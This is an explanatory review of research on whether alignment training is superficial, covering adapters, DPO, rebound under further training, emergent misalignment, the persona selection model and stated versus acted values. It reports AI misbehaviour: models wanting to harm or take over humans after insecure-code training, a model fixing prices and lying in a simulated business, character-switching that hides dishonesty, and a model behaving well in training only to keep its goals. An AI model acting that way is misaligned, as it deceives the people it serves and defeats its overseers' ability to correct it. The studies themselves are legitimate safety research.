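Counting tokens can understate a change, though, because a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning, as "not" does in "The television does not have 8K resolution". The pretrained model in this test also has to continue text that the chat model began. Once feedback on the student's essay starts with "Your argument is convincing because", both models will probably go on to praise it, even if the pretrained model would have started differently. A few early tokens can determine whether a model refuses a request or corrects a user, and Lin and colleagues found that the differences were largest near the start of an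 answer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) similarly reports that alignment training concentrates probability on fewer options early in an answer.

Training changes more than style on tasks that need reasoning. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples of maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. For the maths and multi-step questions, improvements in formatting levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning kept improving. On all four tasks, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b depends on the model and task. With b = 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. This growth must eventually slow because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

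They also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 maths examples. The first solved 14.7% of a set of maths problems and the second solved 46.5%, but GPT-4o preferred the first copy's answers in 84% of comparisons and the second's in under 1%. On multi-step questions, however, it favoured the more accurate copy by 57% to 20%. Much of LIMA's success with evaluators may therefore come from how quickly a model can learn a style they like.

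These experiments count against the strong claim that later training adds almost nothing to a model's abilities. They used supervised training on tasks with known answers, so they provide little evidence about values.

### The length of the shortest program

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute persists because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. They propose measuring how much information someone must add to a model before it performs a task well:

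complexity of a task at performance δ, given a model = length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ

The program's length includes any prompt, training examples or new parameters it contains, but not the model itself or standard software libraries. The hypothesis is then that, once a pretrained model is available, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a long one.

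| Model and task | Performance before | Performance after | Length of program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, school maths | 30% or less | 72.2% | 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) |
| Olmo 3 32B, school maths | 30% or less | 78.4% | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) |
| Olmo 3 7B, English to French | 22.6 | 34.4 | 3,992 bits (about 500 bytes) |

The translation scores are BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a reference version. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take these results as support for the hypothesis. They reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that a task may need little extra information for good performance but a great deal for the best possible performance, so the definition has to include the target level of performance.

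In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) counted as superficial only the knowledge a pretrained model gains when its final output layer is retrained, and found that reasoning needs more than this knowledge. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what one layer can extract. They also show that retraining this layer gives neither short programs nor high accuracy.

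Post-training made good performance much easier to reach. The pretrained version of SmolLM3 3B reached its best score on the maths problems, 58.4%, with a program of about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, the best score was 82.8%, and programs longer than about 1 kilobyte hardly improved the score. Part of this improvement may come from practice on similar problems, because the post-training data included the training sets for these tasks.

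Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so researchers can only report the shortest one they have found. Finding a short program shows that a change needs little information, but failing to find one does not show that the change needs a lot.

A short program can also have serious effects. The instruction "Tell every customer that the product has the feature they want" is 62 bytes long, and a chatbot that followed it would mislead customers about a large share of the products. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured maths, translation and instruction following, and their results do not show how much information it takes to make a model honest or dishonest.

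### Small changes in the parameters

Some researchers call a change superficial because it alters few parameters, or alters each one very little. For example, developers often train a small add-on called an adapter, with less than 1% as many parameters as the model, and leave the model itself unchanged. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that such figures can be misleading. Other researchers have compressed the effect of fine-tuning to about 1 bit per parameter, but for a 3-billion-parameter model that is still 3 billion bits, about 100 times the size of the largest training set in their experiments.

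Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produce less toxic text. They had first identified vectors in the model's parameters that promote toxic language when active. DPO barely changed these vectors, and every part of the model they compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Together, many small changes steered the model away from toxic text, but researchers could still use the same vectors to produce it.

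DPO had therefore bypassed the toxic features without removing them. This finding is separate from the mathematical result that the optimal model keeps some probability on every answer the reference model could give. A model could lose the toxic vectors and still have a tiny chance of writing something toxic.

GPT-2 is small and old, and other behaviours may change differently. For example, Du and colleagues found that later training in Llama changed the direction that controls refusals much more than the truth direction. Even in GPT-2, the small change in parameters made a real difference to the text, but this result doesn't show whether the lower toxicity would survive further training or carry over to very different prompts.

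### Changes that further training can undo

Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, studied whether models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour. They gave pretrained models supervised training and saved several versions during it. They then compared training an earlier version to behave like a later one with training a later version to behave like an earlier one. Training back towards the earlier behaviour gave a lower training loss for every model and dataset they tested. They call the tendency to keep the original behaviour "resistance", and the quick return to it under opposing training "rebound".

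Ji and colleagues explain this in terms of data compression. Pretraining uses far more data than later training, so it influences the model more. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes how, as a consequence, models that received more training on good behaviour performed better at first but deteriorated faster when researchers fine-tuned them on bad behaviour. A model that deteriorates faster can still end with a higher score, for example if it falls from 90 to 70 while another falls from 70 to 60. The 2026 paper adds that the examples furthest from the aligned model's own predictions trigger the most reversion.

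Reversion is a practical concern for anyone who releases a model's parameters, because users can then train it further. It matters less for a model that people can reach only through a company's website. Reversion doesn't show that the original change affected only style, because a model might become much better at checking essays and then lose that ability under further training. Ji and colleagues' comparison used supervised training, so it does not measure how firmly RLHF changes a model.

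### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside that task. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world, although the training examples contained no such statements. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

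Training a model on insecure code can make it broadly misaligned, but not when the user's prompts in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code. The code is identical in both cases, so the broad change must depend on what the act of writing it implies in each context.

In October 2026, Wu, Li and colleagues reported a related effect in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They started from a psychological theory that people's beliefs about themselves shape many of their reactions. The experiment covered three pairs of opposite beliefs: being worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, and incapable or capable.

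The researchers trained small adapters for each of six beliefs in ten open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The training data for each belief were about 343 short replies that a person with that belief might give to everyday events, such as a late bus. The replies rarely contained words that named the belief. The models then had to choose between six replies, one for each belief, in new situations. The questions concerned matters absent from training, such as how the speaker would cope or explain what had happened.

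Before training, the models chose the reply matching any given belief 16.7% of the time on average. Afterwards, they chose the reply matching the trained belief 31–41% of the time. During training, the models had instructions to reply as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. Without these instructions, or with instructions to be a helpful assistant, the increase was still 44–88% as large.

The training also affected whether models answered questions they could get right. Models trained on the belief that they were incapable chose "I don't know" more often than those trained on the belief that they were capable. On questions that both groups got right when this option was unavailable, the first group chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the second. Wu and colleagues had predicted this effect before testing it, and it appeared in all five sets of trained models.

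In this experiment, training a small adapter on a few hundred examples produced a change that carried over to new roles and tasks. So a change can be broad even when it comes from little data and few trained parameters. But the models continued to refuse harmful requests. On the questions used to measure emergent misalignment, they gave misaligned answers at most 0.1% of the time.

Both experiments trained models to imitate examples rather than using ordinary RLHF, and in each of Wu and colleagues' training sets, all the examples were written from the same belief. The effect weakened when they replaced some of the replies with ones written from another belief. Disagreement among RLHF evaluators might weaken such effects in the same way, unless many evaluators share a preference that points to the same character.

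Wu and colleagues use "belief" to mean a pattern of responses rather than what a model represents as true. They could produce most of the behavioural effects without training, by describing the belief in a prompt. The models could therefore already produce much of this behaviour, and training made it the default.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic offer an explanation for such effects. In their account, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate a wide range of characters, or personas, because predicting human writing requires predicting what many different people and fictional characters would say. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Users mostly interact with this character, and its traits largely explain the AI assistant's behaviour. Marks and colleagues call their version of this idea the persona selection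 model and credit earlier writers with the general idea.

On this account, training on an answer strengthens the traits of a character who would give that answer. Someone who slips insecure code into a colleague's program is more likely to be malicious, but someone who writes it on request may just be helpful. This would explain why the user's request makes such a difference.

The same reasoning applies to honesty. Suppose a company wants its assistant to keep its instructions confidential. It could train the assistant to say that it doesn't know the instructions or that it can't reveal them. Both replies keep the secret, but Marks and colleagues predict that training it to give the false one would make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere. If so, rewarding a shop's chatbot for one kind of false claim could make it less honest on other subjects. The shop experiment offers modest support,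 since misleading answers also became more common outside the shop, though the increase there was much smaller.

Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside models. Researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Others found a direction in post-trained models that separates assistant-like characters from the rest, and the same direction exists in the pretrained versions. In one comparison, under 1% of the features in a post-trained model were new. Marks and colleagues caution that features reused from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

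It is an open question whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's goals. At one extreme, the language model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only to pursue them. At the other, it works like a neutral simulator, and all goals belong to the characters it plays. In between, training might teach the model a simple way to switch characters. For example, if training rewards keeping users engaged, the model might learn to switch to whichever character holds the user's attention, even though none of the characters has that goal. The system would then pursue engagement, and a developer who studied only the Assistant's character would miss it.

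Switching between characters could also make a model dishonest even if none of the characters lies. In another of their examples, a model has learned two characters: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Training rewards the model for being knowledgeable but denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn a version of Alice who lies, or switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, so if the model switches, a search for a lying character would find nothing.

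An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text the Assistant does not write. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and one it strongly prefers to avoid. In one version, heads meant the user would ask a probability question and tails meant the user would ask for a plan to poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variations, the pretrained version usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. This counts against the view that a trained model only predicts what a user would write. Marks and colleagues note that several explanations fit the result, including goals outside the Assistant and the Assistant's traits affecting other text.

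The theory warrants caution because it is hard to refute. Marks and colleagues count human-like behaviour as evidence for it and explain much of the rest as faulty simulation. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, then told the user that this was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a character with contradictory traits and failed. They may be right, but almost any mistake could be explained this way.

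Wu and colleagues' results also only partly fit the theory. When they presented the training replies as the thoughts of someone called Sam, the models' judgements about Sam changed somewhat more than their judgements about themselves. But in every version of the experiment, their judgements about a third person, Jordan, who never appeared in training, changed nearly as much as their judgements about themselves. A change in one character's traits should not have affected Jordan so strongly, so the training may have altered something more general, such as how the models explain people's reactions.

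The theory may also become less accurate as developers do more reinforcement learning. Systems can learn to pursue a goal without starting from human examples, as chess and Go programs have done. Marks and colleagues accept that much more post-training could create goals outside any character, but they did not find the theory less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

In RLHF, evaluators compare individual answers without being asked whether those answers could all come from the same person. They might reward blunt honesty about a computer program and flattery about a poem. Training could then produce an Assistant with a complicated character, or one with different characters in different situations.

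### Stated and acted values

If training gave a model stable values, its stated priorities should help predict its choices. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, tested this with 16 values, including truthfulness, care and privacy, drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. They first asked two models directly which value in every possible pair mattered more, wording the question five different ways.

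They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which each possible action served different values. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has exaggerated the results of an experimental medicine. Reporting this would be truthful, but very sick children might lose access to the treatment. The researchers ranked the values by how often each model chose the actions that served them.

| Model | Correlation between stated and acted rankings | Consistency of stated values | Consistency of acted values |
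|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.115 | 0.629 | 0.692 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.318 | 0.550 | 0.762 |

A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and −1 would mean opposite ones. For both models, privacy ranked 14th when they were asked directly but first in their choices. With only 16 values, correlations this weak are compatible with no relationship. Asking these models about their values was therefore a poor way to predict their choices, though the correlations don't show that the models reversed their stated priorities.

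The value rankings implied by the models' choices were fairly consistent across settings such as healthcare and education, which suggests that the choices were not random. But the rankings depended on who was affected. On average across ten models, justice ranked about seven places higher and truthfulness about four places lower when the consequences fell on humans than when they fell on other AI systems.

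The models "acted" only by choosing between written options, and nothing happened as a result. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the dilemmas and decided which values each action served. Human annotators checked 150 of the dilemmas and mostly agreed with its decisions. Even a person with settled values might rank those values differently in a general question about privacy than in a dilemma about a particular patient, because the stakes differ.

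GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are older models, so their results may not hold for current ones. Marks and colleagues mention a more recent case that involved a longer series of actions. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business with instructions to maximise profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. This shows that a recent assistant can put an assigned goal ahead of honesty, at least in a simulation, but it does not give a new correlation because they do not report a matching set of stated values.

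A model might also behave well during training only to avoid having its goals changed, in which case its behaviour in training may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

None of these results shows how much preference training contributed to the models' values. Researchers could find out by giving the same questions and dilemmas to open models before and after that stage, as they have done for sycophancy.
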